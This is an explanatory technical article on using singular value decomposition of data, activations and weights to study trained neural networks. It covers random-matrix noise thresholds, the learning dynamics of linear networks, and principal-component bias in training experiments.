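# Singular vectors of data as a way to study trained neural networks, and what they reveal about learned features

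## What is decomposed: data, activations and weights

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a method from linear algebra that splits any matrix, or table of numbers, into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. Statisticians use it to compress data and to separate signal from noise. Machine-learning researchers also use it to study trained neural networks. They decompose a network's training data, or the numbers inside the network, and compare the largest patterns with what the network has learned.

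A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector a layer produces for one input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A large network has billions of weights, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own, so a method that reduces a matrix to a short ranked list is appealing. Producing such a list is easier than determining whether its items correspond to anything the network uses.

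### The decomposition, worked through on four points

The SVD writes a matrix $A$ as

$$A = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

The $v_i$ are the right singular vectors and the $u_i$ the left singular vectors. All have length 1, the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $s_i$ are ordered from largest to smallest, and the full list is the spectrum of the matrix. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the relation $A v_i = s_i u_i$, which means that the matrix $A$ maps each right singular vector to the matching left singular vector, scaled by the singular value. A triple $(u_i, s_i, v_i)$, read as a pattern linking inputs to outputs, is a mode.

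Take four data points, (2,1), (1,2), (−1,−2) and (−2,−1), and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. Each column averages zero, so the data are centred. Then

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing this by the number of points gives the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning, are (1,1) and (1,−1), with eigenvalues in the ratio 18 to 2, so the direction (1,1) accounts for 90% of the variance. The singular values of $X$ are the square roots of 18 and 2, about 4.24 and 1.41. The left singular vectors have one entry per point and are (½, ½, −½, −½) for the larger pattern and (½, −½, ½, −½) for the smaller. When multiplied out, the two patterns contribute (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) to the first point, which add up to the original (2,1).

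The right singular vectors of a centred matrix with examples as rows are the principal components of the data. Centring is easy to forget, and omitting it can greatly change the singular vectors. If we shift all four points by (10,−10) and don't centre them, the shape of the cloud stays the same, but the leading right singular vector becomes (1,−1), the direction of the average, with 98% of the total.

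Researchers compare two directions by their overlap, the absolute inner product of two unit vectors. It is 1 if the vectors lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute value is used because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Whether an overlap is high depends on the dimension. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, treat overlaps above 0.5 as substantial in a space of that size. They keep the best match among 768 candidates, which raises the chance level to a little over 0.1, still far below 0.5.

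### Effective rank, and the two formulas behind the name

A spectrum is a long list, and researchers often want a single number for how many directions carry the variation. The effective rank turns the spectrum into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, takes their entropy, and exponentiates it:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

For the four points, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.38, somewhat more than one direction but well below two. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that a spectrum with $K$ equal eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere gives exactly $K$.

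Those shares came from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If we use the singular values instead, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer becomes 1.75. The literature uses the same name for both versions. Roy and Vetterli proposed the measure in 2007, but *OpticalRec* (2026) credits them with the singular value version, while *Connectivity structure and dynamics* credits them with the eigenvalue version.

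On real activations the gap can be very large. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured both versions on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose activations have 1,024 dimensions. At a middle layer the eigenvalue version was 1.06 and the singular-value version, called RankMe, was 120. A single direction there carries 99.5% of the variance, and it dominates the eigenvalue version because eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values. Rescaling the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) to the same length raised the eigenvalue version from 1.06 to 309. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both measures, but standardises each coordinate before computing the eigenvalue version and uses the unstandardised data for RankMe. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and how the data were preprocessed.

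### The matrices that researchers decompose

Singular value decomposition works the same way on any matrix, but the meaning of a singular vector depends on what the matrix's rows and columns represent.

| Matrix (rows × columns) | Left singular vectors | Right singular vectors | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (examples × input coordinates) | how strongly each example shows a pattern | patterns of pixels or other input coordinates | the data |
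| Input-output correlations (outputs × inputs) | patterns of outputs | patterns of inputs that go with them | the data, labels included |
| Word co-occurrences (words × neighbouring words) | groups of words that keep similar company | kinds of company | the data |
| Next-token distributions (continuations × contexts) | continuation patterns | context patterns | the data |
| Activations (inputs × units of a layer) | how strongly each input drives a direction | directions in activation space | both |
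| Weights (output units × input units) | directions in which the layer writes | directions to which the layer responds | the network |
| Measured responses (token sequences × parts of the network) | combinations of token sequences | combinations of network parts | both |

Researchers can compute the data matrices before a network exists, so the matrices are useful for predicting which directions it will learn. If the trained network contains the same directions, the agreement cannot be an artifact of the measurement.

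*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the input-output matrix as the average, over examples, of the output vector times the transposed input vector. If a network has no nonlinear functions, trains on squared error, and receives whitened inputs (rescaled so that every direction varies equally and independently), the targets affect its weights only through this matrix.

Next-token distributions can also be arranged as a matrix, with a column for every possible context. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy language in which a full stop leads either to a capitalised word or to a new line. The SVD gives two modes, one for the average mix of the two continuations and one for the contrast between them. Contexts that reliably favour one continuation load heavily on the contrast mode. A real language has too many contexts to write the matrix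 down, so researchers work from samples.

Activations depend on both the data and the network. Their principal components will change if the network processes legal documents instead of computer code, even though its weights stay the same. Decomposing the weights avoids this dependence on the data. But a layer may respond strongly to a direction along which its actual inputs never vary, and the SVD of the weights alone can't reveal this.

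A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, slides small filters across an image. Its weights form a four-dimensional array, not a matrix. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) compare two ways to flatten this array into a matrix. One puts each filter in a row, and the other builds a much larger matrix that acts on the whole image at once. Both reproduce the layer's output exactly, but they have different singular values and vectors. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the smaller matrix because the larger one obscures that the layer applies the same filters everywhere.

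### Telling a pattern from noise

Even a matrix of pure noise has a leading singular vector. Before calling a leading pattern meaningful, a researcher needs to know how large its singular value could be by chance. Random matrix theory provides this baseline. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) describes the field's central question as what one can infer about the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a large matrix from summary statistics of its entries.

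The relevant result is the Marchenko-Pastur law. Take an $n \times m$ matrix, with $n \le m$, of independent random entries with mean zero and variance $1/m$, and let $c = n/m$. As the matrix grows, its singular values fill the interval from $1-\sqrt{c}$ to $1+\sqrt{c}$, with density

$$\frac{\sqrt{4c-(x^2-1-c)^2}}{\pi c x}$$

A noise matrix of 1,000 by 4,000 has $c = 1/4$, so its singular values lie between about 0.5 and 1.5.

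Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens when such noise hides one real pattern of strength $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below $c^{1/4}$, here about 0.71, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise range and the overlap between the computed leading vector and the true one tends to zero. The pattern exists, but the leading vector no longer points to it. Above the threshold the singular value breaks away from the range and the squared overlap for the left vector tends to

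$$1 - \frac{c(1+\theta^2)}{\theta^2(\theta^2+c)}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the singular value is 1.58, barely outside the range, and the overlaps are only 0.77 for the left vector and 0.61 for the right. With $\theta = 2$, they rise to 0.96 and 0.89. So a singular vector whose value is inside the range reveals little about a pattern even when there is one, and a vector whose value is just outside matches the pattern only partly. The limits are accurate even for matrices of modest size. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, planted patterns of strength 3 and 2 in 100 by 200 noise matrices and measured squared overlaps of 0.94 and 0.86, within 0.001 of the prediction.

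Weights suit this baseline best, because most networks start training from random weights that follow the law. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained a network with three hidden layers to sort small images into ten classes. After training, most of the singular values of its weight matrices still followed a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve. They also tested whether the entries of each right singular vector looked like draws from a bell curve, as those of a random vector would, and only vectors with large singular values clearly failed.

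Directions in the weights that look like noise can still hold something learned. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to copy a "teacher" network whose own weights are random, where even a perfect copy will look like noise. Meaningful outliers can also lie below the noise range. Staats and colleagues found such singular values in several language models, with vectors that overlap strongly with those of the activations.

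The cutoff between signal and noise is an estimate. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two fitting methods on a layer with 1,024 singular values, and one classified 226 as signal while the other classified 260. The difference was in patterns near the cutoff and had little effect on how well the retained part should match the true signal.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same law as a reference for activations. The law is less suited to activations because it assumes independent entries, while neighbouring tokens in a text are related and even an untrained network's activations inherit correlations from its inputs. An activation eigenvalue above the edge the law predicts may therefore reflect only correlated inputs. Input-output correlations have a similar problem. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* notes that without whitening, the noise takes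 on the covariance of the inputs, and the simple threshold no longer applies.

### Perpendicular vectors and tied values

Two further difficulties come from the algebra, so more data will not remove them. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, but the directions a network uses to represent properties need not be. The four points above are plus and minus (2,1) and plus and minus (1,2). If each of these two directions, about 37 degrees apart, represents a real property of the input, the SVD returns their average, (1,1), and their difference, (1,−1), instead of the directions themselves. The average has an overlap of 0.95 with both, so a high overlap with a known direction is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. The mismatch is unavoidable under superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

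Requiring singular vectors to be perpendicular also affects the ones that carry no information. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) describes a simulation that added a few structured patterns to a random 1,024 by 512 matrix. The remaining vectors then had an average p-value of 0.71 on the bell-curve test, compared with 0.5 for truly random vectors, because being perpendicular to the structured vectors had narrowed their spread.

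Ties between singular values are the other difficulty. For the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), the two singular values are equal, and any perpendicular pair of directions is a valid answer. Near-ties are the practical worry, because small changes in the data can then change the singular vectors a lot. Moving the first point to (1.1, 0) makes the horizontal axis the leading direction, while moving it to (1, 0.1) makes the leading direction almost exactly diagonal. When singular values are close together, it is safer to compare the whole plane that the vectors span than the individual vectors. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem similarly compares a computed vector with the span of all planted vectors of the same strength.

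### Features, mechanistic analysis and "spectral signatures"

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, and researchers often model it as a direction in activation space. In mechanistic analysis, they explain a network's behaviour by its features and the computations that connect them, called circuits. They test an explanation by removing or altering a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, where the directions need not be perpendicular.

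A principal component is a direction along which activations vary a great deal. It need not be a feature, because the calculation doesn't test whether later layers use that direction. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, one direction accounts for 99.5% of the variance. Wang traces it to massive activations, a known quirk in which a few units take enormous values. The 99.5% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model represents lies along that direction.

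The phrase "spectral signature" is confusing because it has at least three uses. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used it for the trace that tampered training examples leave in the covariance spectrum of a network's activations. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses it as the name of the 2018 paper's detection method. Gordon and colleagues borrow the language of spectroscopy. They measure how parts of a language model respond to small changes in the data, group token sequences that provoke similar responses, and write that "clusters are the spectral signature of patterns".

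Other papers use the phrase for any informative shape in a spectrum. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a set of numbers, one for each weight matrix, that describe how slowly the large eigenvalues tail off. These numbers serve as a fingerprint for tracing which base model another model descends from. The fingerprint involves no data and no singular vectors, so it cannot identify any particular feature a model has learned.

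## Theory: linear networks learn the singular modes of their data one by one

For linear networks, a very simple kind of network, researchers can prove that the learned directions are the singular vectors of the data. A linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them, so its output is the input multiplied by a chain of matrices. A single matrix could compute the same thing, so linear networks have little practical use. But training adjusts the matrices separately, and each one's changes depend on the others. As a result, learning goes through plateaus and sudden improvements, much as it does in ordinary networks, and researchers can solve the process exactly.

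### Where training ends

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. If its hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has fewer units than the input has coordinates, the network has to compress the input. Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that when a linear autoencoder with $p$ hidden units is trained to minimise the squared error, the unique best solution projects each input onto the space spanned by the first $p$ principal components.

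They also described every other point where the error is locally flat and training could in principle get stuck. Apart from degenerate cases, each choice of $p$ components gives one such point, and its error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out. For the earlier four points (2,1), (1,2), (−1,−2) and (−2,−1), a network with one hidden unit can keep the direction (1,1), which leaves a total squared error of 2, or (1,−1), which leaves 18. The solution that keeps (1,−1) is a saddle point, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others, so a small change in the weights is enough for training to leave it. Baldi and Hornik proved that every flat point except the best solution is a saddle.

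Saddles can still slow training. In a companion paper, Baldi notes that saddles with lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead downhill. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that in linear networks of any depth, every local minimum is a global minimum. He also proved that deeper networks have some saddles with no direction of negative curvature.

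The best solution determines the space that the hidden units span, but not what each unit does. Multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix, and the second by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a random-looking mixture, with the units contributing evenly. Individual units would therefore probably not match principal components, even though together they span the right space.

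### Why each mode follows an S-shaped curve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the path that training takes. Their network has two weight matrices, $W_1$ from the input to the hidden layer and $W_2$ from there to the output. It learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Let $\Sigma$ be the input-output correlation matrix, with singular values $s_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. If the inputs are whitened and the steps are small, the weights follow

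$$T\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top(\Sigma - W_2W_1), \qquad T\frac{dW_2}{dt} = (\Sigma - W_2W_1)W_1^\top$$

The time constant $T$ is inversely proportional to the step size. The bracket is the part of the data's correlations that the network has not yet learned. Each layer changes in proportion to this unlearned part multiplied by the other layer's weights, so both layers change slowly when their weights are close to zero.

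The next step is to rewrite both matrices in terms of the singular vectors of $\Sigma$. If neither layer mixes different modes at the start, neither ever will, and the matrix equations split into a separate pair for each mode. Write $c$ for the mode's strength in the first layer and $d$ for its strength in the second:

$$T\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad T\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

With small random weights, $c$ and $d$ start out roughly equal. Setting them equal and writing $a = cd$ for the mode's strength in the network as a whole gives

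$$T\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the strength at the start. This is an S-shaped curve. While $a$ is small it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $s$, but so little is there to multiply that nothing seems to happen. Then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$.

The mode is half learned at $t = \frac{T}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$. Take two modes with $s = 4$ and $s = 1$, both starting at $a_0 = 0.001$. The stronger reaches half its final strength at about $1.04T$ and the weaker at about $3.45T$. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. Starting from smaller weights makes the stages more distinct. With $a_0$ a thousand times smaller, the half-way times become $1.90T$ and $6.91T$. The rise from 10% to 90% of final strength still takes about $0.55T$ for the stronger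 mode and $2.2T$ for the weaker.

A one-layer linear network has no such stages. Its modes follow $T\,db/dt = s - b$, without the factor $a$ that holds back a weak mode in the two-layer case. Starting near zero, every mode is half learned at about $0.69T$, whatever its singular value. Both networks end up computing the same function, so the order of learning comes from depth. For $L$ weight matrices with equal starting strengths, Saxe and colleagues derived

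$$T\frac{da}{dt} = L\,a^{\,2-2/L}(s-a)$$

which reduces to the one-layer equation for $L=1$ and to the two-layer one for $L=2$. As $L$ increases, so does the power of $a$. In deeper networks a mode that starts weak therefore gets going more slowly relative to its later growth.

### Plants before roses

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the formula to study why children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones. The smallest dataset in the paper has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and must produce its properties. All four items share one property, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals).

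Each item has three properties, shares two with the other member of its group and shares one with each item outside it. This is enough to work out the modes:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Relative singular value | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 0.76T |
| Animals versus plants | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.11T |
| Canary versus salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.83T |
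| Oak versus rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 1.83T |

The times are calculated from the formula, using the scaling and the starting strength of 0.0001 from Saxe and colleagues' simulation. The last two modes have equal singular values, so their tidy labels depend on a convenient choice of directions within the plane they span.

The broad distinction has a larger singular value because all four items contribute to the contrast between animals and plants, while only two contribute to the contrast between canary and salmon. In this small dataset, the broad distinction has the larger singular value whenever members of the same group share more properties than items from different groups do. Saxe and colleagues proved more generally that finer distinctions always have smaller singular values when the data come from a branching tree, in which each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small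 chance of flipping along every branch. The time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level, so if every branch splits into nine, each level takes about three times as long as the one above it.

However, if related categories such as birds and fish differ enough, the middle level of the hierarchy can have the largest singular values, in which case the network learns it before the broader distinctions. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this is why people often find "bird" easier to learn and use than either "animal" or "robin".

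The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. A salmon can't fly, but the modes for "all items" and "animals" both raise the network's prediction that it can, because the canary flies. Only the canary-salmon mode cancels this, and the network learns that mode later. With the numbers in the table, the prediction climbs to about 45% of the value for a true property before it falls back to zero. A one-layer network never makes this kind of mistake, because at any given time all its modes have reached the same fraction of their final strengths.

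The hidden layer develops in the same order. When training starts from small weights, each mode has strength $\sqrt{a}$ in the hidden activations, and $v_i$ gives the items' positions along it. The left singular vectors of the activation matrix (items × units) are therefore the item patterns in the table, and they are the same in every training run, apart from the tied pair. The right singular vectors, which are directions in activation space, depend on the random starting weights and differ between runs. Centring the activations would remove the mode that all items share. This is the clearest case in which the singular vectors of data and activations must match, but the match is only in how the network arranges its inputs, not in what individual units do.

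### Patterns buried in noise

Real training data contain errors, and a network that learns every mode of its data will learn the noise too. *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) extended the theory to noisy data. A "teacher", a linear map with only a few modes, generates outputs, and a "student" network trains on those outputs with random noise added. Because the inputs are whitened, the student's input-output matrix is the teacher's matrix plus a matrix of pure noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem covers this case.

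Let $\theta$ be the strength of a teacher mode relative to the noise, and $c$ the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, assumed to be at most 1. Above the theorem's threshold of $c^{1/4}$, multiplying the overlaps for the left and right singular vectors gives, after some simplification,

$$O(\theta) = \frac{\theta^4 - c}{\theta^2\sqrt{(\theta^2+c)(\theta^2+1)}}$$

which starts at zero and approaches 1 as $\theta$ grows. The strength of the mode in the training data is also larger than its true strength, because noise inflates it. Lampinen and Ganguli ran many of their simulations with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, for which the threshold is 0.84 and the noise singular values extend up to 1.71. The formulas then give:

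| True strength | Singular value in the training data | Combined overlap | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.71 (edge of the noise) | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 92% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 16% |

The last column is the squared error on new inputs, as a share of the teacher's squared output, assuming the student learns the one real mode at the best possible strength and none of the noise modes. Below the threshold, more data can help, but longer training or a larger student won't, because the student learns along singular vectors that do not contain the pattern. Once there are at least as many examples as inputs, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the effective strength of every real mode.

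The growth formula shows why stopping early limits the damage from noise. For a real mode of strength 3 and a starting strength of 0.001, the student learns half of the real mode by about $1.24T$, but doesn't learn half of the strongest noise modes until $2.18T$. Between these times, it has learned most of the pattern and little of the noise. After that, the training error keeps falling while the error on new inputs rises. Early stopping also keeps the student from fully learning the inflated strength of the real mode. The best strength is the true one multiplied by the overlap, here 2.75, but with more training the student would approach 3.25.

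If the teacher has several modes, no stopping time suits all of them, because by the time the student learns a weak mode, it has overshot on the strong ones. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore propose a method without gradual training. It computes the SVD of the training data, shrinks each singular value above the noise range to its best strength, and sets the rest to zero. They prove that this never does worse than gradient descent in their setting. The method works this well only because the student is linear, but it shows that the singular vectors contain everything a linear network can learn from such data.

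In simulations with one and three teacher modes, the predicted error curves closely matched those of the trained networks. The lowest test error depended on the teacher and hardly on the student's size, as long as the student was large enough to learn all the teacher's modes. The theory also explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Randomising the outputs spreads the variation of a few strong modes over many weak ones, and weak modes take longer to learn.

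#### Learning two tasks together

Suppose one student learns two tasks with the same inputs but separate outputs, and each task has a single real mode. Whether joint training helps depends on the strengths of the two modes and the overlap $q$ between their input patterns, but not on their output patterns. If both modes have strength $\theta$, the combined task has a mode of strength $\theta\sqrt{1+q}$ for what the input patterns have in common and one of strength $\theta\sqrt{1-q}$ for how they differ.

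This can lift a pattern over the threshold. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, two modes of strength 0.8 are each too weak to learn alone. If their input patterns are identical, the joint mode has a strength of 1.13, which is above the threshold of 1 for the combined 100 outputs. If $q$ is only 0.5, the joint mode has a strength of 0.98 and remains undetectable. When a task is already easy to learn, adding a poorly aligned second task makes learning worse, because the leading joint mode mixes two different input patterns and the mode that would separate them is weaker and closer to the noise.

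### What the theory assumes

*Starting weights.* The exact formula requires both layers to start aligned with the data's singular vectors, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls "task-aligned initialization". Real networks start from random weights, but if these are small, the parts that mix different modes shrink away and the formula remains a good approximation. Lampinen and Ganguli found that randomly started students lagged behind aligned ones because they first had to find the singular vectors, though both reached nearly the same lowest test error. The lag was much longer with three hidden layers than with one. But according to the review of earlier work in *The Accuracy Well* (2026), starting weights in deeper linear networks need not be nearly as small for the modes to appear one after another.

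Large starting weights affect how a network represents its data, as well as the timing of learning. When Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data, two that started from small weights arranged the items in their hidden layers in almost the same way, apart from a rotation. Two that started from large weights learned the same input-output function but arranged the items differently. So without small starting weights, the data's singular vectors may still describe what a linear network computes, but they no longer determine the leading patterns in its activations. Researchers call learning from small weights the "rich" regime. In the "lazy" regime, the network's initial state largely determines how its outputs change during training.

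The derivation uses the exact average gradient, whereas practical training estimates it from small random batches of examples. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that with small batches the network learns the modes in the same order, but learns each one later. The random fluctuations along a mode are largest shortly before the network has fully learned it.

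A different update rule can reverse this order. Muon, a newer training method used for the language model DeepSeek-V4, takes an approximate SVD of each weight update and makes all its singular values equal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on linear networks and found that all modes grow at the same speed, so the time to complete one is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. A mode with $s=1$ finishes in half the time of one with $s=4$, whereas gradient descent learns the $s=4$ mode first. They saw a similar contrast in a small nonlinear image network. The order in which a network learns its data's modes therefore depends on both the data and the training method, and results for gradient descent may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

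*Whitened inputs.* The inputs need not be whitened if their principal components align with the right singular vectors of the input-output matrix. The modes still separate, but the input variance along each one affects when the network learns it. If two input directions matter equally for the output, the network learns the one with higher variance first. For example, if both directions have a true weight of 1 but their variances are 4 and 1, and both learned weights start at 0.001, the network learns half the weight for the high-variance direction by $0.86T$ and half the weight for the other by $3.45T$.

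If the two sets of directions differ, the modes interact and the simple formula fails. Saxe and colleagues compared the directions for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images, and found that they approximately agreed. Anyone can run the same check on a new dataset before training a network.

*Linearity* is the most restrictive assumption, because it limits the network to what the input-output correlations contain. For example, if two inputs are independently +1 or −1 and the target is their product, both correlations are zero. The correlation matrix then has no modes and a linear network learns nothing, while a small nonlinear network can learn the rule perfectly. The matrix's singular vectors give no information about the features the nonlinear network would use.

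Nonlinear networks behave similarly on some tasks. Saxe and colleagues trained one with a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity on 32 items with 1,000 properties generated from a tree, and its modes grew roughly as the linear formula predicts. They warn that the agreement probably depends on the task. With small weights, such a network is nearly linear, so the theory should fit best early in training and may fail later. Lampinen and Ganguli tested networks whose units pass positive values unchanged and shrink negative ones. These also learned in stages and then overfitted, but they began overfitting earlier than linear networks did. Their explanation is that in a nonlinear network, noise modes can "stow away" on strong modes that the network has already learned.

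Some researchers extend the theory to nonlinear networks by building them out of linear parts. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, by calculating how linear modules train. Determining whether larger nonlinear networks follow the singular vectors of their data requires experiments.

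## Training experiments: do nonlinear networks follow the principal components of their inputs?

Researchers train nonlinear networks and compare what they learn with the SVD of their inputs. Most of these experiments find a match early in training, when the networks mainly use the directions along which the inputs vary most. The match usually fades later, and in some networks it hardly appears.

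### High-variance directions come first

Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, started with a theorem about linear networks with very wide hidden layers. Unlike Saxe and colleagues' growth formula, it doesn't assume whitened inputs. Let $d_j$ be the variance of the inputs along principal component $j$, summed over all examples, and $w_j$ the weights that the network as a whole gives to that component. With $L$ layers of weights and step size $\mu$, after $t$ steps of gradient descent

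$$w_j(t) \approx (1-\mu L d_j)^t\, w_j(0) + \big[1-(1-\mu L d_j)^t\big]\, w_j^{\text{best}}$$

The labels determine the best weights, but the speed of learning depends only on the inputs. If $\mu L d_j$ is 0.1 for one component and 0.001 for another, the network takes about 7 steps to get halfway to the best weights for the first and 693 for the second. There is no plateau, because a very wide network with ordinary starting weights learns much as a one-layer network does. The formula holds only early in training. A more complicated version holds for longer, and $d_j$ still controls the speed. Hacohen and Weinshall also proved a weaker result for a two-layer ReLU network. It covers only the beginning of training and assumes symmetrically distributed inputs.

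A deep nonlinear network has no single set of weights for each component, so researchers tested such networks indirectly. They trained 100 small convolutional networks to classify photographs of five kinds of small mammals and, throughout training, measured their accuracy on images reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising. The networks therefore relied most on the leading components early in training and learned to use the others later.

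This could explain why different networks tend to learn the same images first. For each image in a set of cats and dogs, Hacohen and Weinshall measured how early the networks classified it correctly and how many leading components a linear classifier needed to get it right. The two measures were strongly correlated (−0.93), with the networks learning images that needed few components much earlier. But an image that a linear classifier can recognise from a few components may be easy for any method.

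Whitening the images is a better test because it removes the differences in variance. If these differences determine the order in which networks learn images, whitening should make separately trained networks agree less on that order. In linear networks, the agreement collapsed. The nonlinear networks were VGG-19s, which are 19-layer convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Their agreement fell only modestly across all images, but by half among the 20% they learned fastest. Variance therefore seems to matter a lot at the start and much less later. The size of the effect is uncertain because whitening also amplifies faint noise in the images, which could make the order less consistent.

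In another experiment, they amplified 1.5% of the principal components tenfold in the training images. Stopping training early improved accuracy on ordinary images much more when the amplified components were those with the lowest variance than when they were those with the highest. This fits the theory if the lowest-variance components are mostly noise, as researchers often assume for natural images, because the networks would learn that noise last.

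### Variance and simplicity

Networks also tend to learn simple functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes, before more complicated ones. Hacohen and Weinshall argue that this preference, called spectral bias, can't fully explain the order in which networks learn images. Linear networks can represent only simple functions, yet they also learn images in a consistent order. Variance can't fully explain the order either, because nonlinear networks still partly agree on it when the images are whitened.

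Hacohen and Weinshall also estimated how complicated a function each image requires, using the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to the same class. When they found neighbours by comparing raw pixels, this share had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.51 with how early networks learned the image on three datasets, but only 0.01 on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they compared activations in the layer before the output, the correlations were 0.54 to 0.85. They suggest that variance governs the start of learning and simplicity matters more once the network has formed its own representation. But training groups activations by class, so an image the network is slow to learn will probably end up among images of other classes whether or not it requires a complicated function.

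More recent work combines the two effects in one formula. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, studied kernel regression, a method for fitting nonlinear functions that is equivalent to training certain infinitely wide networks. They assign each polynomial of the principal components a number, and the method learns polynomials with larger numbers from fewer examples. If $\gamma_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the numbers for a single component and for a product of two different components are

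$$c_1\gamma_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_2\gamma_i\gamma_j$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the kernel and the typical size of the inputs. Suppose $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and three components have variances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The product of the two strong components gets 0.2, so the method learns it before the weak component on its own, which gets 0.05. A linear network could never learn the product.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for bell-curve (Gaussian) data in two limiting cases and found it accurate on several sets of real images. They then trained ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, on a larger version of CIFAR-10. These networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, even in the rich regime. Predicting how well a method will learn a real task also requires knowing which polynomials the labels depend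 on, which can't be determined from the input covariance.

A preference for high-variance directions can lead a network to the wrong feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses the task of separating coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the training data, 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. The first two principal components mostly capture colour, and networks pick up colour early. But colour is also a much simpler feature than shape, so this experiment can't show whether networks learn it early because of its variance or its simplicity. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation biases* that the features a network learns first tend to be favoured in its activations, so the order of learning can also affect later measurements.

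### First-layer filters and random labels

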